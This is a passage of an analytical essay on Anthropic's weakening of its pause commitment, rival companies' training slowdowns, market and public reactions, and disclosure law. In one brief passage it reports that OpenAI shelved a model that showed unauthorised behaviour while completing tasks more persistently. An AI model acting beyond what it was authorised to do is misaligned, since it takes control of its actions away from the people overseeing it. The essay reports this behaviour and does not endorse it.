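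There is a large gap between these two cases. Anthropic has no duty to delay if one rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation it says it fears most. If any rival adopts a better safeguard that would also be practical for Anthropic, a separate clause requires Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match it, but not to delay anything in the meantime.

Even the promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is 12 weeks ahead and considers any lead under eight weeks insignificant. If it stopped completely while its rivals continued, the promise would end after four weeks, whether or not the model was safe. Since Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is close.

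Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. This table lists the changes that matter most for a pause or for outside scrutiny of one.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception; up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
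| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No required protection against theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause; roadmaps, risk reports and Appendix A |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
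| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New definition of automated AI research; fewer staff guaranteed the full risk reports |

In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic responded to readers who thought it had ruled out pausing unilaterally. By version 3.4, Anthropic had written in Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety in cases the appendix did not cover. Anthropic called the change a clarification, which is fair because nothing in version 3.0 had forbidden a pause, but any company can consider pausing without a policy.

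Version 3.4 also defined "highly capable" more exactly. Anthropic's models meet the definition if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain each year, from three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, they would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in a year.

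This part of the definition depends on how fast AI improves overall. If AI tools did most of the research but other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed steady, Anthropic would not consider this part met, because the steady trend might continue. The company could therefore rely heavily on automated research without triggering its strictest remaining promises.

Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees guaranteed access to the unredacted Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all regular-clearance staff would see them. Now Anthropic must show them to at least 200 people, which was under 4% of its workforce by the end of September. Other cleared staff still get a version with few redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. But employees who read the full reports are best able to notice if the public version hides something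 important.

### The case for dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports. He saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others release models with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

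Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, also objected that the old rule discouraged honesty about risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop for years, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He said readers could expect a more candid assessment if nothing drastic followed from it.

Karnofsky also thought the highest security requirements were out of reach. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky believed that a demanding but achievable goal motivates people, as it did when Anthropic's staff made its models harder to misuse, but that people given an impossible goal spend their time arguing about what it means.

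The thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Anthropic noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

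Karnofsky doubted that a lone pause would alarm anyone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in the future and had written a private document about when it would be, but he didn't trust himself to turn those circumstances into a rule.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but were mostly persuaded. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. They preferred an open change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and had thought a pause unlikely anyway.

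The point about honesty is the most persuasive, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has explained away an inconvenient test result. But it also applies to the new policy. A finding that a model is "highly capable" can still oblige Anthropic to delay or to admit outside reviewers, so staff still have a reason to avoid that finding, even if the stakes are lower.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone for a period of weeks, which weakens the claim that one company can't. Months earlier, in February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that slowing down alone was impossible without regulators. The slowdowns don't weaken Karnofsky's argument about a pause lasting years, but they do suggest that Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended promise with a short one, such as a fixed delay after certain test results, instead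 of removing it.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics focused less on whether the new policy was sensible than on what Anthropic's staff had said about the old one. In an earlier online exchange, someone had complained that the old policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the conditions were clear, not that they wouldn't change. Both thezvi and Habryka found this unconvincing, because a company that can change the conditions whenever it meets them has not committed to stopping.

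Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought critics were using Hubinger's remark unfairly but accepted their wider complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company's text and many of its employees had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thought sensible. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. This is better evidence than any critic's memory of a conversation, because an employee has little reason to exaggerate his own company's fault.

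Karnofsky, by contrast, says he never expected these policies to produce a large voluntary pause and wanted them to prepare the ground for regulation. He helped the non-profit METR develop the idea, and an early METR description of it suggested exceptions for reckless competitors. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what. Still, he wished the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

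Anthropic may have benefited from that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, suggested that the company had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that it had helped somewhat with recruitment, though he thought an older belief, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation, because he had seen voluntary policies as a way to test rules before governments adopted them.

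Anthropic could also have warned people sooner. Thomas recalled that from January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0, and Karnofsky began pressing for the change the following month. The version Anthropic published in May 2025 still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy. People deciding whether to work for Anthropic that year would have wanted to know that the promise was in doubt, although a company can't announce every internal debate about its policies, and according to thezvi, the board approved the change only "very recently".

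In a narrow sense, Anthropic kept its word, because the written policy always allowed revisions and the company changed the pause rule before announcing any model that would have triggered it. But it did not keep the promise that some of its employees had described to outsiders, and it appears to have done little to correct those employees.

Habryka thought Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for having made the policy. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. He thought that stopping only because of an old promise would look as if the company had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

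Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, said that as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to later do something expensive for safety had broken its promise "as soon as the bill comes due". He made one exception for Demis Hassabis, who had turned down higher offers for DeepMind in favour of one from Google that included an ethics board.

Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025 are a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's rule. The company had promised them in advance and introduced them even though they required work from many teams and inconvenienced some customers. But that same month it narrowed the security requirement by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to guard against. It argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of people, which stolen weights were less likely to cause. The rule is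 therefore too sweeping, though Yudkowsky was right about the most demanding part of the policy.

### Does a broken promise cost more than none?

People who had believed Anthropic were the most upset. One reader of thezvi's post had "given up entirely" on taking the company's statements at face value. Yudkowsky had never believed the policy, so he had no trust to lose. The same reader was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had laughed at the idea of safety. Within this small community, breaking a promise does seem to have drawn a harsher response than never making one.

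That comparison leaves out the benefits of the promise while it lasted. For more than two years, it helped Anthropic recruit and answer its critics. A company that gains trust from a promise and later loses the same amount has still benefited from that trust in the meantime. Breaking the promise leaves the company worse off overall only if the final loss is greater than the gain, which is one reason for critics to stay angry even when they agree with the new policy.

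The loss also extends beyond Anthropic. thezvi argues that the revision made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other, and Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding new safeguards. Fewer people would then believe a company that meant to keep its promise.

The damage to Anthropic was limited. OpenAI still matched Anthropic's September 2026 promise to admit embedded evaluators, so at least one rival took that promise seriously enough to respond. All the evidence about trust comes from people who follow AI safety closely and write about it. A proper test of whether Anthropic lost trust would compare a wider group's ratings of Anthropic before and after February with its ratings of a company that had never promised anything.

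Some critics have since changed how they describe Anthropic's plans. Habryka objected when Thomas used the word "committed" for the new Risk Reports, and proposed saying that the company intended to publish them. thezvi accepted the correction and promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week pretraining delay announced in November may or may not qualify, depending on what he meant by "extended", so his promise has the same weakness as those he criticised.

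### Promises that wait for rivals

Anthropic's matching pledge of June 2026 applied only if the other leading developers slowed down and did so verifiably. The verification requirement strengthens Tech Trenches' objection that Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge, because even if every rival slowed down, Anthropic could reasonably say that it had no way to check.

The AI company employees who wrote to the US government that July were still asking for tools to control the pace of development, so they probably didn't think adequate ones existed. Until someone can confirm what happens inside a rival's data centres, the pledge shows other companies what Anthropic would like to do but can hardly oblige Anthropic to act.

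Appendix A has the same difficulty, although it compares safeguards and doesn't require rivals to slow down. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor close to a highly capable model, and a competitor may keep its best models and security arrangements secret. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions that couldn't be relied on to solve the coordination problem, and thought it would do little good or harm.

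When companies did match each other in 2026, on embedded evaluators and capability measurements, one company was responding to a single competitor's public act. It did not have to wait for the whole industry or inspect a secret data centre first.

A matching pledge about training could copy that design. Anthropic might promise to delay its next training run by four weeks if OpenAI announced a delay of at least four weeks and let an evaluator confirm it. OpenAI could then trigger the promise by itself, and everyone would know if Anthropic failed to respond. A third company might use the month to overtake both, so the two would probably agree only to a short delay.

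### Why some promises were easier to drop

The promises differ mainly in how easily an outsider could tell that the moment to act had arrived.

| Promise | Condition | Who judges it | Exception published in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A safety-minded rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | None needed; details left to each case | OpenAI kept competing |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Models outgrow the required safeguards | Anthropic | Yes; narrow at first, wider from 2024 | Stricter safeguards in 2025; pause promise withdrawn in 2026 |
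| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk stays above the company's own limit | Each company | None for rivals' conduct | Anthropic's new policy now fits them poorly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI | Yes, with public notice | Partial slowdown in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's Appendix A (2026) | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at every close rival | Anthropic | Built into the conditions | No public sign that either condition was met |
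| Anthropic's June pledge (2026) | Other leading developers verifiably slow down | Left open | Built into the condition | Some rivals kept going |

A clear trigger makes it easier to tell when a company has broken a commitment, even in a small way. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, a lapse it could report only because the rule set a specific number. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be true, but if a company relaxes every precise rule it fails to meet, its rules will eventually stop constraining it.

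No promise in the table gave the decision to an outsider. If Anthropic had let an independent body declare that a model had crossed a threshold, its staff would have had less reason to avoid that conclusion. The company has moved a little in this direction by letting the Trust request outside reviews. Those reviewers can publish their disagreement with a Risk Report, but they can't stop a training run.

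Exceptions published in advance mattered less than the developer's power to rewrite its promise. From 2024, Anthropic's policy included an exception in case rivals acted recklessly, which some critics had studied. Anthropic never announced that it was using the exception. That announcement would have meant telling the public that its own models were adding to a serious danger. Anthropic changed the policy instead, which required no such admission.

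Anthropic can still change its policy easily. Under version 3.4, the board can approve a revision after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. A rival that had slowed down because of an Anthropic promise could therefore learn that the promise had been withdrawn only on the day it stopped applying. If Anthropic had to give six months' notice, it could still change its mind, but it could not drop a promise in the same week that it decided to launch a dangerous model.

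## How do investors, customers, staff, governments and the public react?

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's market value. The six-week delay probably doesn't account for a gain that large. The evidence about other audiences is often just as hard to interpret, because something else important was usually happening at the same time.

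### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares proves so little

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a share's price. They estimate what the share's return would have been without the news, then subtract that from its actual return to get the "abnormal return". In a common version, this estimate is *a* + *b* × (the market's return), where *a* is the share's average return when the market is flat and *b* is how strongly the share follows the market. Economists estimate *a* and *b* from earlier trading days, usually 100 or more.

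Suppose the market rose 1% on 30 November, and Anthropic's shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, with no drift. The expected return would be 1.5% and the abnormal return 14.4%. Whether 14.4% is unusual depends on how much the shares normally move for no apparent reason. If such moves are typically 2% a day, 14.4% is more than seven times the normal size, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If they are typically 8%, it is only 1.8 times the normal size, and the usual statistical test couldn't rule out chance.

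Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, which gives five returns from one close to the next. That is far too few to estimate what is normal for them, and the price had been swinging wildly:

| Date | Price of an Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83, the price in the initial public offering (IPO) |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the start of trading, $97.17 at the close |
| 24 November | $82.78 in early trading |
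| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest point |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close |

Most of the share prices come from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German article for investors, and the close on 27 November is calculated from the next day's percentage rise. The shares had already gained 24% between their low on 25 November and that close. They rose another 8.3% on 3 December, with no new delay to explain it.

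Even with a longer trading history, an event study could not have separated the effects of two pieces of news that arrived on the same day. Rumours of an encryption breakthrough had spread over the weekend. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that several factors were at play but treated the rumours as the main one. Reuters then reported during the day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

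The rumours had some basis. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical shortcut through post-quantum encryption standards. Using it would take a large quantum computer, which nobody has built, and Anthropic said the result did not affect the security of current systems, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic股價狂飆16% 密碼學有重大突破、與OpenAI齊呼控管AI發展*. Investors could still have taken the result as a sign of how capable the unreleased models were.

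The timing of the rise gives a rough idea of how much of it the essay could explain. Nolan reports that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that they were later up about 10%, at $101.10. More than half of the day's gain had therefore occurred by the open, when investors had already had time to react to the essay. But the encryption rumours were also circulating before the open, so the first 7% can't be credited to the delay.

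Index funds, which have to buy the shares that join the index they track, were another source of demand. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that such purchases, across all the major indexes, could exceed $19 billion in Anthropic's first month. But traders had known about the MSCI date for more than a week and could have bought in advance. Index buying may have helped Anthropic's shares, but it doesn't always lift a share price. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

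Investors may already have known about the delay, because Anthropic had probably disclosed it in its October prospectus. If so, on 30 November those who had read the prospectus learned only about the 14-day wait, Amodei's proposals for a law and further details of the delay.

Tech Trenches acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, but still concludes that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost". That conclusion is too strong, because the delay could have taken 3% off the price while the other news added 19%. The episode shows only that a company can announce a delay without its shares falling that day.

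### The sell-off in September

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so any stock market reaction to its pauses would have to appear in the shares of its listed partners. The most exposed is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI. Its shares swing too widely for anyone to detect a 2% or 3% move caused by news of a two-week training pause. NDTV Profit reported in *SoftBank's 16% Rout Puts Its $64.6 Billion OpenAI Bet Under The Scanner* (2026) that they fell as much as 16.58% on 20 November during a general sell-off in technology shares. Two weeks later they went from a gain of as much as 15% to a loss of as much as 10% in a single day.

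Investors reacted to a call for everyone to slow down. Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk agreed with him over the weekend. On Monday, AI shares fell around the world. By mid-morning in New York, Nvidia was down 3.2% and an index of chipmakers was down about 6%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank fell by as much as 13%.

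Other news may also have moved share prices that day. Traders saw a nearly 89% chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, inflation was accelerating, and oil had jumped to about $108 a barrel. Bloomberg reported the same day that SoftBank had taken out a larger loan than planned, according to *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman had also just ruled out an OpenAI stock-market listing in 2026, citing safety, as The Straits Times reported in *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. With a later listing, SoftBank has to wait longer before it can easily sell its stake.

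Which shares rose and which fell is more informative than the size of the fall. Shares in software companies that AI might disrupt rose, with ServiceNow up 3.8% and Adobe 3.6%. Fear of higher interest rates would not normally raise software shares while lowering chip shares, but fear of slower AI development could do both. In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) suggests that investors were separating companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. She reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were up on the day. The Straits Times reported Meta down more than 1.4% in early trading, so this part of the pattern depends on the time of day.

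The losses therefore fell mainly on suppliers, who had not called for a slowdown. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times asked who would pay for data centres if demand for computing grew more slowly, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain. A pause by one company should hurt suppliers much less, because its rivals would keep buying chips and the company itself usually puts its existing chips to other uses.

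### What recalls suggest

Product recalls offer a much larger sample of companies admitting that something may be unsafe. In a 2009 event study in the *Journal of Marketing*, Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu examined consumer product recalls in the United States between 1996 and 2007. They found that recalls hurt share value more when companies acted early and on their own initiative than when they were slower and more passive. They attribute the difference to investors taking a swift recall as a sign that the company knows the harm is severe.

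Anyone who reads that an AI company has stopped a training run could infer that something went wrong. Amodei seems to have anticipated this, since he said explicitly that no incident had caused the pretraining delay. Investors who don't believe such a denial may penalize the company for a problem it doesn't have.

In other ways, a training pause is unlike a recall. A company that recalls a product has to collect or repair goods it has already sold, and injured customers may sue, whereas a company that delays pretraining has nothing to refund and can keep selling its existing models. A hidden defect is always bad news for a toaster company's investors, but an AI company may stop work on a model for the undisclosed reason that it is unexpectedly powerful. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a recall, although no customer had bought the model yet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety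 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Studies of product recalls also show how fragile such results can be. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the direct costs of the recalls, and that competitors lost value too. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of such losses. Estimates of how investors reacted to Anthropic's announcement are probably even less reliable, because the recall studies covered many events at companies with long trading histories, while Anthropic has made only one announcement about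 slowing or pausing, on its seventh day of trading.

### Did customers leave?

OpenAI's sales grew fast in the quarter when it paused. It told investors that its run rate, which projects current revenue over a full year, grew 77% in the third quarter of 2026, and that its business from companies grew 107%, according to UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data*. That quarter included all of the August slowdown and most of the September pause. Customers did not leave in large numbers when OpenAI stopped some of its training, which makes sense, since the models they were paying for still worked.

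Growth then stopped. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The *Journal*'s sources blamed much of this on the sluggish debut of GPT-6.2. A buyer disappointed by a new model would have reacted the same way if OpenAI had never paused.

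The release hold's effect on OpenAI's products makes it harder to judge how customers reacted to the hold itself. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and did not release the 6.2 models until November, so for some weeks it had no new flagship to sell. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, and Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models. Some customers may have moved to a rival because its newest model was better than anything OpenAI then offered. The hold would have contributed to such a loss even if the customer had never heard of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also cut the price of some models, which can hold revenue down even if no customer leaves.

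Separating these effects would require weekly data on spending by businesses that buy from both companies. If their spending on OpenAI dropped when it announced a training pause, before any rival launched anything, the announcement probably caused the drop. If spending dropped only when a rival's new model went on sale, that would suggest the new model was the cause. A fair test would also compare businesses that heard about the pause with similar ones that didn't, though nearly all buyers of AI models must have heard about it.

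Private investors followed much the same pattern. OpenAI was still discussing a funding round of about $30 billion in October, after both of its pauses. By early December, after the disappointing sales, it was seeking $20 billion, and the valuation under discussion had fallen from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. This fits the view that investors mind weak products more than short pauses, but AI shares in general also fell sharply in November.

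Some customers may prefer a cautious supplier. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says that companies sometimes become more interested in a responsible practice when customers choose Anthropic because of it, but he gives no numbers. The idea is plausible, since a bank that lets AI agents into its systems wants them to follow their instructions. But the bank benefits from the better model that a delay might produce, and would not necessarily pay more because the developer announced the delay.

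### Staff and safety researchers

The most dramatic opposition to Anthropic came before its November announcement, so it can't have been a response to it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the week before Amodei's first essay. According to Reuters, he warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. Several prominent safety researchers also broke with the company during the autumn, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before Anthropic's stock market listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of AI, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, as the shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

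Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and a trial of a measure to slow recursive self-improvement. The critics may have had some influence, although the prospectus suggests that Anthropic had decided on the delay before the protest. The critics could reasonably conclude that public pressure works and that they should apply more.

People who want AI to slow down mostly welcomed the announcement but thought it inadequate. Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts and called the essay "a step in the right direction", but he thinks the safety work needs many years. In his group's forecasting model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He saw some value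 in Anthropic's 14-day trial as practice.

METR, which Anthropic had allowed to review internal data and interview staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that had taken Anthropic six weeks the year before would take about three. METR gave a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

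thezvi's objection is more basic. He thinks Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely without explaining why he believes it, and he doesn't see how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong in time to stop. He also rejects the general claim that Anthropic's record bears out its strategy, because in his view the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and at other times doesn't. A longer delay wouldn't answer any of this. It would take a detailed argument that the next model is safe.

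There is less evidence about recruitment, where Anthropic says its reputation helps it most. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He is in a position to know, but the claim also helps Anthropic recruit. A better measure would be the share of job offers accepted before and after an announced slowdown, compared with the same figure at a rival. Current staff probably care more about how their company handles an internal warning than about any essay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, which gives other researchers there a reason to speak up and less reason to quit.

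### Governments

Neither the US nor China, the two governments that matter most to the race, welcomed the September call for a slowdown. President Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Later that month he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. According to Mint's *US market crash*, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering" and said confrontation and competition could disrupt global AI governance.

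Both governments were objecting to a slowdown of the whole industry. Trump won't slow the American industry, but he has no obvious reason to mind if one company delays its own model. He met AI executives in Washington the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The slowdowns in August and September by companies acting alone didn't persuade him that the country needed to slow down, much as Karnofsky had predicted in February.

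Amodei may have been addressing a different audience by November, since the Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress in January and his essay was largely a list of principles for a law. Lawmakers who already favour regulation could cite the delay as proof that a company can survive a delay. But it could also persuade them that companies will act without being forced to, in which case they might not pass a law.

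### Is it a way to burden smaller rivals?

Critics of regulation often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Tech Trenches argues that a company with $81 billion from its listing can easily afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a long waiting period, while a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. Hot Air (2026) expects the result to be protection from competition for the leading American companies, with Anthropic's associates as the inspectors.

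The critics' best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately to Congress. Politico reported on it on 16 October, and the full 37 pages became public three days later. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Critics said this would cancel parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. A member of Anthropic's policy staff soon said the company would revise the language on state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for a regulator with much wider powers and said states should be free to go further.

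One of these complaints, from David Sacks, was that Anthropic's rules would cover too many companies, whereas the leaked draft would have let the government stop very few models. A company could want both, since broad rules would burden its competitors and a narrow power to stop models would spare its own products. But that motive doesn't explain the November proposals well. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed every regulation, and Anthropic, as one of the largest, could face many of those claims.

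The best reply to the charge is that the waiting period would narrow the leader's advantage. The company with the most capable new model would lose the most from being unable to use it for research, so the rule would be an odd choice for a leader that wanted to entrench itself. This reply doesn't work for fixed costs such as testing, which are a greater burden on small companies. How much they affect small companies depends on which models the law covers. Sacks's complaint about start-ups would largely disappear if the law covered only models trained with about as much computing power as today's frontier models, which is a hundred times the threshold he attacked. Lawmakers can make that change whatever Anthropic's motives are, and the company's reaction would be better evidence of those motives than any essay.

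### Is it an advertisement?

A warning about a model also advertises its power, and the encryption story is the best evidence that this can raise a company's share price. Tangermann suggests that publicity alone revived the shares, although the discovery had no practical use without a machine that doesn't exist. If investors reward frightening capabilities, companies have a financial reason to alarm people.

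The blog Tech Trenches also lists warnings by Amodei and his colleagues since 2019 and says that every 2026 warning came close to a product launch or a financing event. For example, Amodei's first essay came ten days before Opus 5.5 launched, and his second came eleven days after the listing. The blogger concedes that this doesn't prove the timing was deliberate.

The pattern proves even less than that, because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events. Between the two essays, it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, filed its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November inclusive, 69 fall within eleven days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had about an 86% chance of fitting the pattern.

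A delay is also a poor way to advertise, since customers can't buy a model that doesn't exist yet. The charge of advertising is stronger against a release hold, where the company describes a finished model's capabilities and sells it a few months later to people who have been reading about it. It is strongest against warnings that require no sacrifice. However, AI shares fell sharply after the September warnings, which counts against seeing them as an advertisement for the industry, though Anthropic had no listed shares at the time.

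An announcement can be both true and good for business. To judge whether a model is dangerous, readers should look at the tests and who ran them. The company's motives matter most when the company is the only source.

### What the public says it wants

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they prefer careful AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. It asked whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. 80% chose maintaining the rules, and 9% chose speed.

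The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults that autumn and got a similar result. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who want a ban with people who want conditions, and the institute campaigns for the position the majority chose.

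The wording of both polls probably made slowing down more attractive. Gallup's question paired safety with data security, which many people want even if they have no view on training runs. Neither question mentioned what respondents might give up, such as getting a better medical tool sooner. Both polls were taken before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

These polls were also about rules for everyone, so they are weak evidence of how people see one company that slows down alone. A person who supports a law may admire such a company, or may see its announcement as an admission that its products are dangerous. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that a company has delayed a model for safety and the other half only that it is working on one, then asking both groups how much they trust the company. If trust was higher in the first group, the pollster could repeat the question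 after telling people that the company had just listed its shares.

### What silence would save

Some costs fall on any company that slows down, whether or not it says so. It gets its next model later, may have to pay for chips and staff that are less useful in the meantime, and can lose customers to a rival with a better product. If it is listed, disappointing sales will eventually lower its share price, even if investors never learn the cause. OpenAI's trouble after September was of this kind, if its release hold contributed to it.

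When a company announces a slowdown, some people suspect it is hiding something worse, some accuse it of ulterior motives, and some complain that the delay is too short. Rivals' sales staff can also mention the announcement to customers. Of the measurements here, only the recall studies suggest that investors may punish a company for acting early, and they concern products already in people's homes. The accusations are easy to find, but there is no good evidence that they reduced Anthropic's or OpenAI's sales in 2026. Unless the announcement itself sets off a scare, a company that slows down would therefore lose most of the same money if it said nothing.

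## What does the law require or forbid a developer to say?

A privately owned developer can usually slow down without announcing it. Anthropic has had less freedom since it listed its shares in November 2026, because a listed company must tell investors about some delays and can't tell selected investors first. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require anyone to announce a slowdown. But a developer that announces one can get into legal trouble for saying something false, or for offering to slow down if its rivals do.

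### What a listed company owes its investors

American securities law doesn't require a company to disclose everything important as soon as it happens. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), it held that the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), lets investors sue over half-truths but not over silence alone. A developer that has quietly stopped training may therefore refuse to discuss its schedule, but it can't say the next model is on track.

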